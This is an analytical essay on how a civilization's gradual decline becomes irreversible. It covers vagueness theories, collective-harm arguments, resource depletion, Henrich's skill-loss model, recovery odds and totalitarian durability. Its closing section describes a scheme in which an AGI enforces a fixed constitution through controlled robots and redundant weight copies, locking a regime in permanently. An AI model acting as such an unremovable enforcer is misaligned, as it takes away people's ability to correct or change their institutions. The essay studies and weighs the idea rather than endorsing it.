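Suppose reasonable speakers may put the threshold for a drastic loss anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. In the steady decline, the potential is then clearly not lost before year 69 and clearly lost from year 230 onward. The roughly 160 years in between are borderline, and the main theories of vagueness treat them differently.

Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view the second premise of the sorites argument is false, since there is a last year in which the potential is intact. Timothy Williamson explains our ignorance of that year by a *margin for error*. Someone who knows that the potential is intact in year 120 cannot be right merely by luck, so it must still be intact in year 121. Nobody has this margin close to the boundary. If all 160 or so years are equally likely to be the last,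 each has a probability of about 0.6 percent. One can ignore that probability for any one year but not for all of them together, because someone who bets against every year in turn is certain to lose one bet.

If epistemicism is right, a gradual decline has an exact point of no return. But according to Williamson, the boundaries of a vague word depend on how people use it and may move when usage changes. The exact year of the catastrophe would therefore depend partly on how English speakers use words. Even if such a date exists, it is of no use to a government that wants to act in time.

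Supervaluationists hold that a vague statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Each threshold from 50 to 90 percent is crossed in some year, so it is true that there is a year in which the potential becomes drastically lost. But different thresholds are crossed in different years, so this is not true of any particular year. The statement "the potential is lost by year 50" is false on every threshold, and "lost by year 300" is true on every threshold. "Lost by year 150" is neither true nor false, because 78 percent of the value has gone by then, which is enough for some thresholds and too little for others.

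This is a natural way to report a blurred date, since it gives an earliest and a latest year without implying more precision. But critics find it odd that "there is such a year" can be true when no year makes it true. The earliest and latest years are also approximate, since a speaker who accepts 50 percent might well accept 49. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

Degree theorists let statements be true to a degree, from 0 for complete falsehood to 1 for complete truth. Suppose that "the potential is lost" is true to degree 0 when half of the expected value has gone and to degree 1 when 90 percent has gone, and that the degree rises evenly with the share lost in between. In year 150 the statement is true to degree 0.7. Each step of the sorites argument is almost completely true, since the degree never changes by more than 0.0125 in a year. But the small shortfalls add up over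 the borderline period to the full difference between truth and falsehood.

Many-valued logic's explanation of why the argument is persuasive seems right, but the numbers need a separate justification. Mark Sainsbury complained that many-valued logic replaces one artificial line with infinitely many, and that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". It also adds little to the dating of a decline. Anyone who can calculate that the claim of loss is true to degree 0.7 already knows that 78 percent of the expected value has gone, and the second figure is more informative.

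The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an argument over whether people can have feelings about a vague boundary. Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of being old. Epistemicists disagree, but Field's view is plausible for the steady decline, where it would be odd to worry in year 138 that the loss had just become drastic. In the other civilization, people could reasonably fear that the latest harvest had used up the last of something they need. When it makes sense to fear having just passed a point of no return, the fear is probably about the process of decline rather than about whether the word "drastic" now applies.

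Historians may also misplace the date for psychological reasons. Diana Raffman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, suggests that a speaker who moves along a series of colours and finally stops saying "blue" will also take back the last few answers. Historians who behaved like this would judge a civilization's potential lost and immediately feel that it had been lost for decades. The earlier date would come from a shift in their judgment, not from new evidence about the decline.

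### Whether any single year makes things worse

A defender of slow decline can argue about value directly, without the word "lost". On this argument, each year of drift leaves the civilization's prospects no worse than the year before, so no year does any harm. *Against the no-difference argument* (Elga, 2023) examines an argument of this kind. A thousand people each decide whether to raise a hand, and a machine causes a victim discomfort at a level set by the number of raised hands. Level 0 is painless and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't tell any two neighbouring levels apart. It seems to follow that raising a hand never makes the victim worse off, so each person may do it.

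If value has a numerical scale, simple arithmetic refutes the no-difference claim. Write V<sub>k</sub> for the expected value after k steps, and let 100 steps together destroy an amount L:

L = (V<sub>0</sub> − V<sub>1</sub>) + (V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>) + … + (V<sub>99</sub> − V<sub>100</sub>)

At least one step must destroy L/100 or more, because if every bracket were smaller than L/100, the sum would be smaller than L. In the first century of the steady decline, L is about 63.4, so at least one year must destroy 0.634 or more, as the first year does by destroying 1.

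This averaging argument doesn't require the loss to be evenly spread. Suppose a hundred libraries hold the only copies of a manual that people need for rebuilding, and the libraries burn down one after another. If a single copy is enough, the last fire could account for the whole loss. But the earlier fires usually reduce expected value too, because each leaves fewer spare copies in case of another fire.

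Defenders of the no-difference argument can reply that a small physical change need not change anything that matters. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, distinguishes the impact of an action, such as an increase in voltage, from the harm it does. Each extra volt increases the impact, but Spiekermann thinks it may not change the pain the victim feels, just as people can see no difference between two very similar patches of colour. A series of such steps could add up to agony even though no single step changes what the victim feels.

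Even if this is right about pain, it gives little support to the same claim about potential. It is doubtful that a pain can go unfelt, but a civilization can lose prospects without anyone knowing, as in Greaves's example of a dictatorship whose permanence is secret. A fall in the chance of recovery from 40.0 to 39.9 percent is a real loss, even though no survey will detect it.

Shelly Kagan argues differently in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), which Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* quotes at length. Kagan concedes that buying one chicken probably has no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. But he says there must be some number T such that roughly every T-th purchase triggers an order for another T chickens. A shopper who doesn't know where the thresholds are has a 1 in T chance of causing T chickens to suffer, or one chicken on average. Similarly, people who know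 that one of the next hundred years will make recovery impossible, but not which one, face a 1 in 100 chance of losing L in any given year. Their expected loss is L/100 a year, the same as the average.

To show that there are thresholds even for pain, Kagan imagines asking the victim at each level whether it hurts. The answer is no at the bottom and yes at the top, so it must change between two neighbouring levels, and Kagan concludes that those levels feel different. Julia Nefsky objected in a reply the same year that this argument dismisses the sorites paradox. The victim's answer might change because of tissue damage that makes no difference to the feeling, and a level that feels different needn't feel worse. Nefsky also thought that tiny differences don't affect some values, such as fairness. If two poor communities share a water supply, giving one of them a few more drops doesn't make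 the division less fair.

Nefsky's point about answers also applies to declines. If someone asked a historian every year whether a civilization had lost its potential, the answer would change at some point, but the change might show only where this historian happens to draw the line.

Hedden's argument doesn't rely on anyone's answers. If each year is *exactly* as good as the one before, then year 100 is exactly as good as year 0. Since it isn't, some year must differ from the one before. Being *almost* exactly as good doesn't carry over in this way, which is why the steps can all look equal. Hedden doesn't solve the sorites paradox and doesn't need to, because what matters is how painful a state is, whether or not the word "painful" applies to it. In a decline, the corresponding quantity is how much potential remains.

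Mark Budolfson's objection to Kagan is more practical. He describes a T-shirt maker who prints 20,000 shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows these figures also knows that one more purchase has almost no chance of reaching that threshold. Hedden replies that real consumers hardly ever know this much. A declining civilization might, for example if it has measured its grain reserves, but its losses carry over from year to year, whereas the T-shirt maker starts again every month. Reserves that cover this year's shortfall will be smaller next year, so they protect much better against one bad year than against a long decline.

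Elga's own objection doesn't rely on numbers or on thresholds that anyone can find. To apply it to a decline, suppose that the decline will stop after a number of years drawn by a fair lottery from 0 to 999, and someone proposes to let it run one year longer whatever the draw. If one more year never makes things worse, the proposal is harmless under every possible result. Without the extra year, each length from 0 to 999 years has a 1 in 1,000 chance. With it, each length from 1 to 1,000 years has that chance. The proposal therefore replaces a chance of no decline with an equal chance of a thousand years of it and leaves every other chance the same, which is clearly a change for the worse.

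So either some year is worse than the one before, or it can be wrong to do something that is guaranteed not to make things worse, or both. Elga's argument doesn't show which year is worse, and it is compatible with theories of vagueness on which no particular year is. Its premises are also hard to reject. They are only that the final level is bad, that swapping a good prize for a much worse one at the same odds makes a lottery worse, and that it is wrong to impose a worse lottery on a victim when nothing else is at stake.

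### Losses with no common scale

The averaging argument fails if the value of a civilization's prospects can't be put on a single scale. Two options are *on a par* if neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. A career in philosophy and a career in journalism might be on a par, since adding $100 to the philosopher's pay needn't make philosophy the better choice. A declining civilization might lose some of its medical knowledge one year while its courts become fairer, and the reverse might happen the next year. Every year could then be on a par with the one before, even though the hundredth is far worse than the first.

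Hedden accepts that such cases are possible and builds one from Parfit's example of torturers who each flip a switch. Every switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes it from throbbing to burning or back, and the two kinds of pain are hard to compare. No switch makes things worse, yet all of them together produce agony. It doesn't follow that flipping is permissible. A rule called Prospectism allows an act only if some consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons with numbers gives no alternative a higher expected value. If there are n people, and each thinks every number of other flippers equally likely, then not flipping comes out ahead by

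(V(O<sub>0</sub>) − V(O<sub>n</sub>)) / n

where V(O<sub>0</sub>) is the value of the outcome if nobody flips and V(O<sub>n</sub>) its value if everyone does. The intermediate outcomes cancel. The result is positive however the comparisons are filled in, because no pain is better than agony. It is also the average loss per step, L/n, which reappears even though no single step has a definite size.

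Unlike the torturers, people in a decline know what earlier generations did, but this matters only near the end. Suppose that a decline can last at most 100 generations, each of which either drifts or holds steady, and that the outcome depends only on how many drift. Generation 40 knows that all 39 before it drifted, and considers every number of later drifters from 0 to 60 equally likely. If it drifts, the total will be between 40 and 100, and if it holds steady, between 39 and 99. The totals from 40 to 99 are equally likely either way, so they cancel. This leaves a 1 in 61 chance of ending with 39 generations of drift if it holds steady, against the same chance of ending with 100 if it drifts. As long as 39 is clearly better than 100, generation 40 should hold steady under Prospectism. Generation 100 has no successors, so it compares 99 generations of drift with 100. These are on a par,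 so under Prospectism it may drift.

Miriam Schoenfield doesn't accept this rule. She holds that nobody is required to choose one option over another when it is certain that neither will produce more value than the other. Hedden doesn't fully defend Prospectism, so the argument establishes only that drifting is wrong on one reasonable theory. But Elga's lottery gives some reason to prefer Prospectism. If every year is on a par with the one before, Schoenfield's principle would permit the extra year whatever the draw. It would therefore permit replacing a chance of no decline with an equal chance of the full thousand years.

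Similar reasoning applies to repair. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) returns to Parfit's case in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives every man about one extra drop, which he may not notice. Nefsky holds that a pint can still make progress towards relieving the men's thirst, even if it doesn't by itself make the difference. Reopening one school could contribute to a recovery in the same way. However, Nefsky denies that a person has reason to add a pint when there is no possibility that enough others will. If the civilization has already lost something it can't recover without, reopening schools may still improve people's lives, but it can't help restore the old prospects.

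Nobody can give an exact year for the loss in a steady decline, but the loss still occurs, and some of the steps towards it still matter. The range of years in which it could be placed depends on how fast expected value falls. If the threshold is set anywhere from a 50 to a 90 percent loss of expected value, the range is about 160 years when expected value falls by 1 percent a year and about 15 years when it falls by 10 percent. The range narrows to a single date if everything depends on one irreplaceable loss, although people at the time may not know when that loss occurs.

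## What prevents recovery: lost resources, skills and knowledge

A decline can become permanent if it removes what people would need to reverse it. They may burn the easily mined coal, which won't come back on any human timescale. They may lose a skill that survives only while many people practise it, although it could return if enough people took it up again. A civilization that has fallen below a certain level may also keep declining after the original cause has passed, because its weakness causes further weakness.

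How much has to survive depends on what counts as recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* that recovery doesn't have to reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as people can restore enough capacity for a viable future. A society with hydroelectric power and electric trams could count as recovered even if it never built another petrol engine.

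### Coal, oil and ores

The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that once the coal, oil and high-grade ores are gone, no species, however competent, can climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology. Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes* reproduces the passage, in which he calls this climb "a one-shot affair."

The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell (2015) reached a milder verdict in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels*, answering "maybe", with extreme difficulty. Much of his concern is with heat, as the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* explains. Smelting metal, making glass and synthesizing fertilizer all take high temperatures, and fossil fuels supply most of that heat. Learning is another problem. Early steam engines wasted most of their fuel, and Dartnell asks whether anyone without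 readily mined coal would ever get the chance to test such machines (reposted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels*, 2016).

Hoyle's argument is strongest for substances that people scatter when they use them, such as phosphorus. Farmers spread it on fields, and much of it washes into rivers and the sea. The argument is weaker for iron, which mining has mostly moved rather than used up. The world makes well over a billion tonnes of steel a year, so a surviving population of 100 million would inherit more than ten tonnes per person from a single year's output, already smelted and lying in the cities.

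Charcoal can replace coal in smelting, and part of Brazil's iron industry still runs on it (Lall, *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels*, 2015). Land limits how much iron can be made this way. If a tonne of iron takes three tonnes of wood and a hectare of plantation grows ten tonnes a year, producing a million tonnes of iron a year needs 3,000 square kilometres of trees, which is manageable, but a billion tonnes needs three million, roughly the area of India. For mechanical power, Dartnell, quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels* (2015), suggests coupling generators to simple windmills and waterwheels, and later building wind turbines and hydroelectric dams. The worry about wasteful prototypes also applies mainly to people who have to discover how engines work, since survivors with a physics textbook could skip most of them. The missing coal matters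 much more if the textbooks are lost too.

The world also still has coal, which Hoyle's argument assumes is gone. Halstead (2022), in *Should we buy coal mines*, gives the output of the world's largest coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, as 66 million tons a year. That is several times what all of Britain mined in a year around 1800, when its industrialization was well under way. So a second industrial revolution could start on a small fraction of what people now mine, provided that simple tools can reach some of the remaining coal. The philosopher William MacAskill, who recommended Dartnell's essay in August 2022, made an exception for a world that had "used up all fossil fuels". Short of that, depletion looks like it would make recovery slower and poorer, reducing the recovery rate but not to zero.

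### Skills that need many learners

Societies can also lose knowledge, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed the best-known model of how this happens. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich reports that when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people 200 kilometres away on the mainland had hundreds more. At one site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools after about 3,500 years ago.

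In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, and nearly all of them fall short. For a given N, the average skill of the next generation depends on how far the typical learner falls short and how much the learners' results vary.

1. The best of N people is better than the average by β ln N, where β measures how widely people vary. A larger group has a better expert, but each doubling of the group adds only about 0.69β.
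2. The most common result of copying lies below the expert's skill by an amount α. A few lucky copiers do much better than this, so the average shortfall is smaller, α − βε, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

Subtracting the shortfall from the expert's lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill grows if this is positive and decays if it is negative. The change is zero at a critical number of learners,

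N* = e<sup>α/β − ε</sup>

The critical number of learners rises steeply with the ratio α/β, which is high for skills that are hard to copy. It is about 620 for a skill with a ratio of 7 and about 4,550 for one with a ratio of 9. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. Excluding children, old people and the sex that didn't practise a given craft reduces N to about 800. At that size the easier skill still improves, but the harder one declines by 1.74β every generation. This fits the archaeological record as Henrich reads it, in which stone tools became somewhat finer while more complex equipment disappeared.

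### Objections from archaeology

In the 2006 comment *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read denies that the losses were harmful. Read argues that the Tasmanians had sufficient tools for their tasks, and that skills more likely disappeared because people changed how they got their food. Henrich had compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego to answer such explanations. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived on seals, birds and shellfish in a colder climate, and they used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. They also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

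Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, attack the evidence more directly. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. (Henrich describes the same canoes as crude canoe-rafts.) If Tasmanians lost the simplest skill and kept harder ones, Henrich's mechanism can't explain the loss.

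Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a less skilled population must switch to simpler tools. If an epidemic reduces the number of fish a group catches with its nets from 100 a day to 90, the group can practise more, trade more, or accept the smaller catch because it has fewer people to feed. Of eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for tool complexity, six found no effect of population size.

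Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that many of those six counted the wrong people. The relevant population is everyone who shares information, so a small group in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large one. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better connected groups accumulated more skill. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* supports the point about contact. Its simulated groups kept complex culture even at low population densities, as long as they adopted practices from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them. But Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper, so their reply doesn't answer the objection about bone points.

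Vaesen and colleagues are less convincing on parents. They point out that children in small societies learn largely from their parents, which would weaken the effect of a larger group. Henrich's paper allows for this by letting people copy the best practitioner only a share p of the time. This multiplies the formula for Δz, the average change in skill, by p, so the critical population size N* stays the same. But it also assumes that children copy their parents with no average loss, since the formula gives no change at p = 0. If copying a parent were as unreliable as copying an expert, and the spread of skill stayed the same, the change would be −α + β(ε + p ln N). With half of all copying from parents and a ratio α/β of 9, the critical number would rise from 4,550 to about 20.7 million. No hunter-gatherer society was anywhere near that large, so either parents pass skills on much more reliably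 than this or the skills that such societies kept have lower ratios. The mechanism is plausible, but its thresholds are not reliable enough to apply to a real civilization.

In a specialized modern society, the population size that matters for preserving a skill is the number of people in that trade. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated a population that either shared all its knowledge or divided it among ten guilds. With 800 people, the population knew about 2,500 tools in both cases. When its size varied between 600 and 1,000, the number of tools ranged from 2,140 to 2,850 with shared knowledge and from 1,520 to 3,580 with guilds. Specialization can therefore let a larger population hold far more knowledge, but the population also loses more of it when it shrinks.

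### Whether skills come back with the people

In Henrich's equation, whether skill rises or falls depends only on the present number of learners, so skill starts to improve again if that number goes back above N*. Suppose a skill with a ratio of 9 has been declining by 1.74β per generation among 800 learners, and the group then grows to 10,000. The skill now improves by 0.79β per generation, so it takes a little over two generations to recover each generation's loss.

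Once nobody practises a skill, people have to reinvent it or learn it from outsiders. Henrich reports that people on the Banks Islands in Melanesia lost the ability to build canoes and were gradually regaining it by the middle of the nineteenth century, though their new canoes were crude and couldn't travel beyond the local islands. On the nearby Torres Islands, people still relied on flimsy bamboo catamarans in the early twentieth century. Lost skills can take far longer to reappear. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, note that many features of the cultural transition in western Eurasia 45,000 years ago had appeared for a time in southern Africa some 45,000 years earlier. They explain this by population density and migration, and *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (2025) notes that researchers often attribute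 sudden losses of technology to shrinking populations or broken networks.

The prospects are worse if the number of learners depends on the skill. Suppose that fishing nets have a ratio of 9, and that an island can feed 6,000 learners with nets but only 3,000 without them. A population of 6,000 keeps its nets indefinitely. Then an epidemic halves the population and lasts long enough for net-making to die out. After the epidemic, the island can feed only 3,000, which is too few to keep the skill even if someone reinvents it. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a change persists after its cause has gone and reversing it takes more than removing the cause.

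*Modeling abrupt cultural regime shifts during the Palaeolithic and Stone Age* (Aoki 2015) presents a mathematical model in which population and technology support each other, and a gradual change in conditions can cross a threshold and abruptly shift the level of culture. In *Cultural bistability and connectedness in a subdivided population* (Aoki 2019), local groups usually stay in one of two states, one of them small and with few skilled members. Adding natural resources can weaken the feedback between population and technology, because land recovers when fewer people use it. But in *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, which simulates skill loss, resource depletion and population together, dense populations lasted only if depletion was slow and hardly any culture was lost between generations. Extinction was common outside that narrow range.

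In two recent models of AI use, hysteresis occurs without any change in population size. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), people choose between working with AI and working unaided, and their skills depend on how many others have adopted AI. If a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1, AI-assisted work is worth 0.8, and unaided work in a population that relies on AI is worth 0.6, then skilled people have no reason to adopt AI, but people who already depend on it have no reason to stop. They would go back only if the value of assisted work fell below 0.6. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) adds that a temporary boost to AI's advantage can push a population into relying on AI, and that the population stays reliant after the boost ends. These calculations describe a possible mechanism and don't show that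 this has happened in any profession.

### The odds after a collapse

Most estimates of recovery concern sudden collapse, and their reasoning is usually optimistic. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so survivors with suitable land and climate would probably farm again. Industrializing again is less certain, since industrialization began only once and then spread by imitation. But survivors would have the ruins of an industrial society, books about its technology and the knowledge that its machines are possible, none of which the first industrializers had.

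They would also probably have a long time to recover. Suppose natural hazards have a one in a million chance of ending humanity in any year, which would be consistent with our genus having lasted more than two million years. Under the formula r/(r + e), a civilization that takes 1,000 years on average to recover has a 99.9 percent chance of doing so before it dies out. The chance is 97 percent if recovery takes 30,000 years, and 77 percent if it takes 300,000, about as long as our species needed the first time. These figures leave out leftover weapons and engineered diseases, and they assume a constant recovery rate. More time wouldn't help if depletion or a feedback like the one with the nets blocked recovery altogether.

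Recovering once may not be enough, because a civilization that regains modern technology also regains the means to destroy itself. Suppose that each time a civilization reaches this dangerous stage, it has a 50 percent chance of becoming secure (for instance, through self-sustaining settlements on other planets), a 40 percent chance of collapsing to a preindustrial level, and a 10 percent chance of extinction. After each collapse, it has a 90 percent chance of industrializing again and returning to the dangerous stage, and a 10 percent chance of never doing so. If Q is the chance that a civilization at the dangerous stage eventually becomes secure, then Q = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × Q, which gives about 78 percent. The table compares this with a case in which each collapse uses up resources, so that the chance of industrializing again is 90 percent after the first collapse and halves with each later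 one.

| Position | Same odds every time | Odds of industrializing halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before any collapse | 78% | 72% |
| After the first | 70% | 54% |
| After the second | 70% | 25% |
| After the third | 70% | 12% |
| After the fourth | 70% | 6% |

If the odds of recovery stay constant, no number of collapses is a point of no return. If they halve with each collapse, a threshold of 10 percent puts the point of no return at the fourth. The number of attempts left then limits the civilization, however much time it has, so saving coal and phosphorus for later attempts could matter more than speeding up the next recovery.

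Minor but lasting damage matters most when success is unlikely on any one attempt. If a persistent pollutant cuts the chance of industrializing from 90 to 88 percent in the constant case, the chance of eventual security falls by about 1 percent of its value. Suppose instead that each arrival at the dangerous stage brings a 5 percent chance of security and a 90 percent chance of collapse, with a 99 percent chance of industrializing again after a collapse. The same two-point cut then lowers the overall chance of security from 46 to 39 percent, a loss of about a seventh. But the model doesn't include how long each stage lasts or what people come to value along the way. A wait of ten thousand years between attempts would let forests regrow, and a harsh interval might leave people who don't want to rebuild.

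### Sudden collapse and slow decline

Some of this optimism doesn't carry over to a slow decline. Survivors of a war or an epidemic can start rebuilding once it ends, but in a slow decline the cause is still at work. If salt is ruining the fields or the schools are failing, recovery can't begin until someone deals with that cause, and the figures above don't measure how likely that is.

Sudden disasters also often harm some regions less than others. MacAskill doubts that even severe heat in the tropics could lead directly to the collapse of civilization, partly because temperate regions would escape fairly lightly (*What We Owe the Future*, 2022, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022). Regions that escape can send seeds and engineers to the others, but there are no such regions when a civilization declines everywhere at once.

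A slow decline leaves experts in their jobs and gives them decades to train successors. After a sudden collapse, the people who ran the power stations will die within a lifetime, and the machines may rust before anyone needs them again. People in a slow decline will use the extra time only if they notice that a skill is in danger.

The comparison reverses for depletion, because a sudden collapse stops mining and leaves the remaining coal in the ground, while people keep burning it during a slow decline. If the accessible coal would last 200 years at the present rate, and consumption shrinks along with everything else by 1 percent a decade, the coal runs out after about 223 years, when the civilization still has 80 percent of its capacities. If people switch to other energy sources first, much of the coal may stay in the ground without anyone protecting it. Protecting it deliberately is hard.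 MacAskill has proposed buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground, but Halstead found that a mine on sale for about $8 million would cost more than $100 million in total, and that leaseholders on US federal land lose their leases if they don't mine.

Skills, by contrast, would disappear in order of difficulty, hardest first. Suppose the number of learners starts at 10,000 and falls by 1 percent a decade. In Henrich's equation, a skill with a ratio of 9.7 begins to decay after about 90 years, and one with a ratio of 9 after about 780. Neither date would look like a turning point to practitioners, because a skill keeps improving until the number of learners falls to N* and is therefore at its best when the decay begins.

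## What prevents recovery: entrenched institutions and changed values

A civilization can keep its mines, libraries and engineers and still fail to recover, because its rulers prevent recovery or because nobody wants it. But laws and attitudes often change back, and many countries that slid towards autocracy later returned to democracy. So anyone who thinks a political or cultural decline is permanent has to explain what would keep it from reversing.

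### Drift, tilts and traps

If each generation moves a society one step up or down a scale of freedom, with equal odds, a society now ten steps below where it started is certain to return to that level given unlimited time. It has an even chance of returning within about 220 generations, or 5,500 years at 25 years per generation.

Slightly unfavorable odds make recovery much less likely. If each step has a 45 percent chance of being upward instead of 50, the society has only a 13 percent chance of ever recovering, and at 40 percent the chance is below 2 percent. A level that no society ever leaves also makes recovery less likely. If that level is ten steps further down, the society has only a 50 percent chance of recovering before it gets stuck, even when steps up and down are equally likely.

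Real societies vary in more than one respect. A random walk on a three-dimensional grid has only about a 34 percent chance of ever returning to its starting point. Similarly, a civilization whose laws, religion and family life all drift will probably never return to its earlier state. But recovery only requires prospects as good as the old ones, which a very different society might have.

Several things could hinder or prevent recovery. The rulers may have no rivals abroad, and their subjects may have nowhere to go. The rulers may have found a reliable way to pick like-minded successors. The public may have become too weak to act, or may no longer miss what it lost.

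### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Totalitarianism, the usual example of a political trap, has so far been a poor one. Writing on Econlib in 2005 to preview a book chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet regime killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

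When a regime is not defeated militarily, Caplan (2010) explains its fall by succession. He argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation of leaders were half-hearted Communists, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. He thinks such half-heartedness is hard to avoid when a regime has freer neighbours, because the regime will fall dangerously behind them unless its future leaders learn about life abroad, and this knowledge tends to demoralize those leaders.

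A world government would face no such dilemma, because it would have no neighbours to keep up with. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, adds that no rival government could overthrow a global regime or show its subjects that a freer society works. The Cato Institute similarly argues that people can't "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere. These arguments concern how long such a regime would last once it existed. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance and social change.

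In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that this estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Even a thousand years is far from permanent. A regime with an even chance of lasting that long has about a 6.7 percent chance of falling in any century (r). If its fall restored humanity's prospects, and the extinction rate (e) were 1 percent a century, the formula r/(r + e) would give an 87 percent chance of recovery.

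The succession problem is much harder over longer periods. Suppose power changes hands every 25 years, and the regime ends the first time a successor lacks the will to continue it.

| Chance that each successor continues the regime | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | practically zero |
| 99% | 67% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 96% | practically zero |
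| 99.9999% | over 99.9% | 96% |

No dynasty or party has ever chosen its heirs with a failure rate as low as one in a million. So if successions remain necessary, totalitarian rule could last a very long time without being permanent. Caplan therefore sees the main technological danger as anything that helps solve the succession problem.

### How advanced AI could preserve a regime's goals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could solve it. MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using a dominant world power that wants to preserve some constitution indefinitely. It would take four steps:

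1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give this AGI the power to enforce it, for instance by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the AGIs in service, which change as they learn, still have the original goals.

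MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Stored copies preserve a regime's goal much more reliably than heirs do. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance per year of being corrupted, and every year the regime replaces any copy that differs from the majority. With five copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With fifteen, this would happen less than once in a trillion years. These figures hold only if copies fail independently. A flaw in the original goal is in every copy from the start, and so is any weakness that lets a rebel take control of the system.

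The scheme also assumes that someone can build AGI and reliably give it a complicated goal, and that whoever controls it can keep rivals from interfering. MacAskill thinks AGI is likely this century and cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, which in 2025 gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045. The scheme doesn't require a single world power, since two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AGIs enforce, if each could check what the other's AGIs are built to do.

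Other technologies could have a similar effect. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. People might also learn to edit their own convictions, and a zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt. And once researchers had discovered nearly everything, people in power would face no new inventions that could threaten their rule.

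MacAskill uses "lock-in" to cover societies whose rulers could change them but never will, as well as states that nobody can leave. He adopts the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, under which a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run shrinks substantially. Lock-in can be good or bad. MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution may already have locked in some of their liberal values, if the United States goes on to win the race to superintelligence and builds those values into its institutions.

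He also argues that a regime could start with very little security. Leaders who can hold on for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If each stage succeeds with 95 percent probability, the regime has a 25 percent chance of getting through the 27 stages needed to last a billion years. By contrast, a regime with a 5 percent risk of falling in every *decade* has only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk per stage starts at 5 percent and halves each time, the regime has a 90 percent chance of never falling. If the point of no return is where the chance of recovery drops to 10 percent, this last regime reaches it at its founding, when its leaders can count on only a decade in power.

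This kind of lock-in depends on machines that need power stations and chip factories, so a civilization that is losing its technical skills will have trouble keeping the machines running. The danger is greater for a civilization whose courts and press have decayed while its engineering has flourished. If someone set up an AGI-enforced constitution at that stage, it might make a reversible decline permanent within a few years.

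### Objections to permanent regimes

Holden Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could lock societies in, keeping them stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists this argument as a weak point of his own case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later filled in much of the detail, but the argument is still about what would be feasible, and nobody has an example to test it on.

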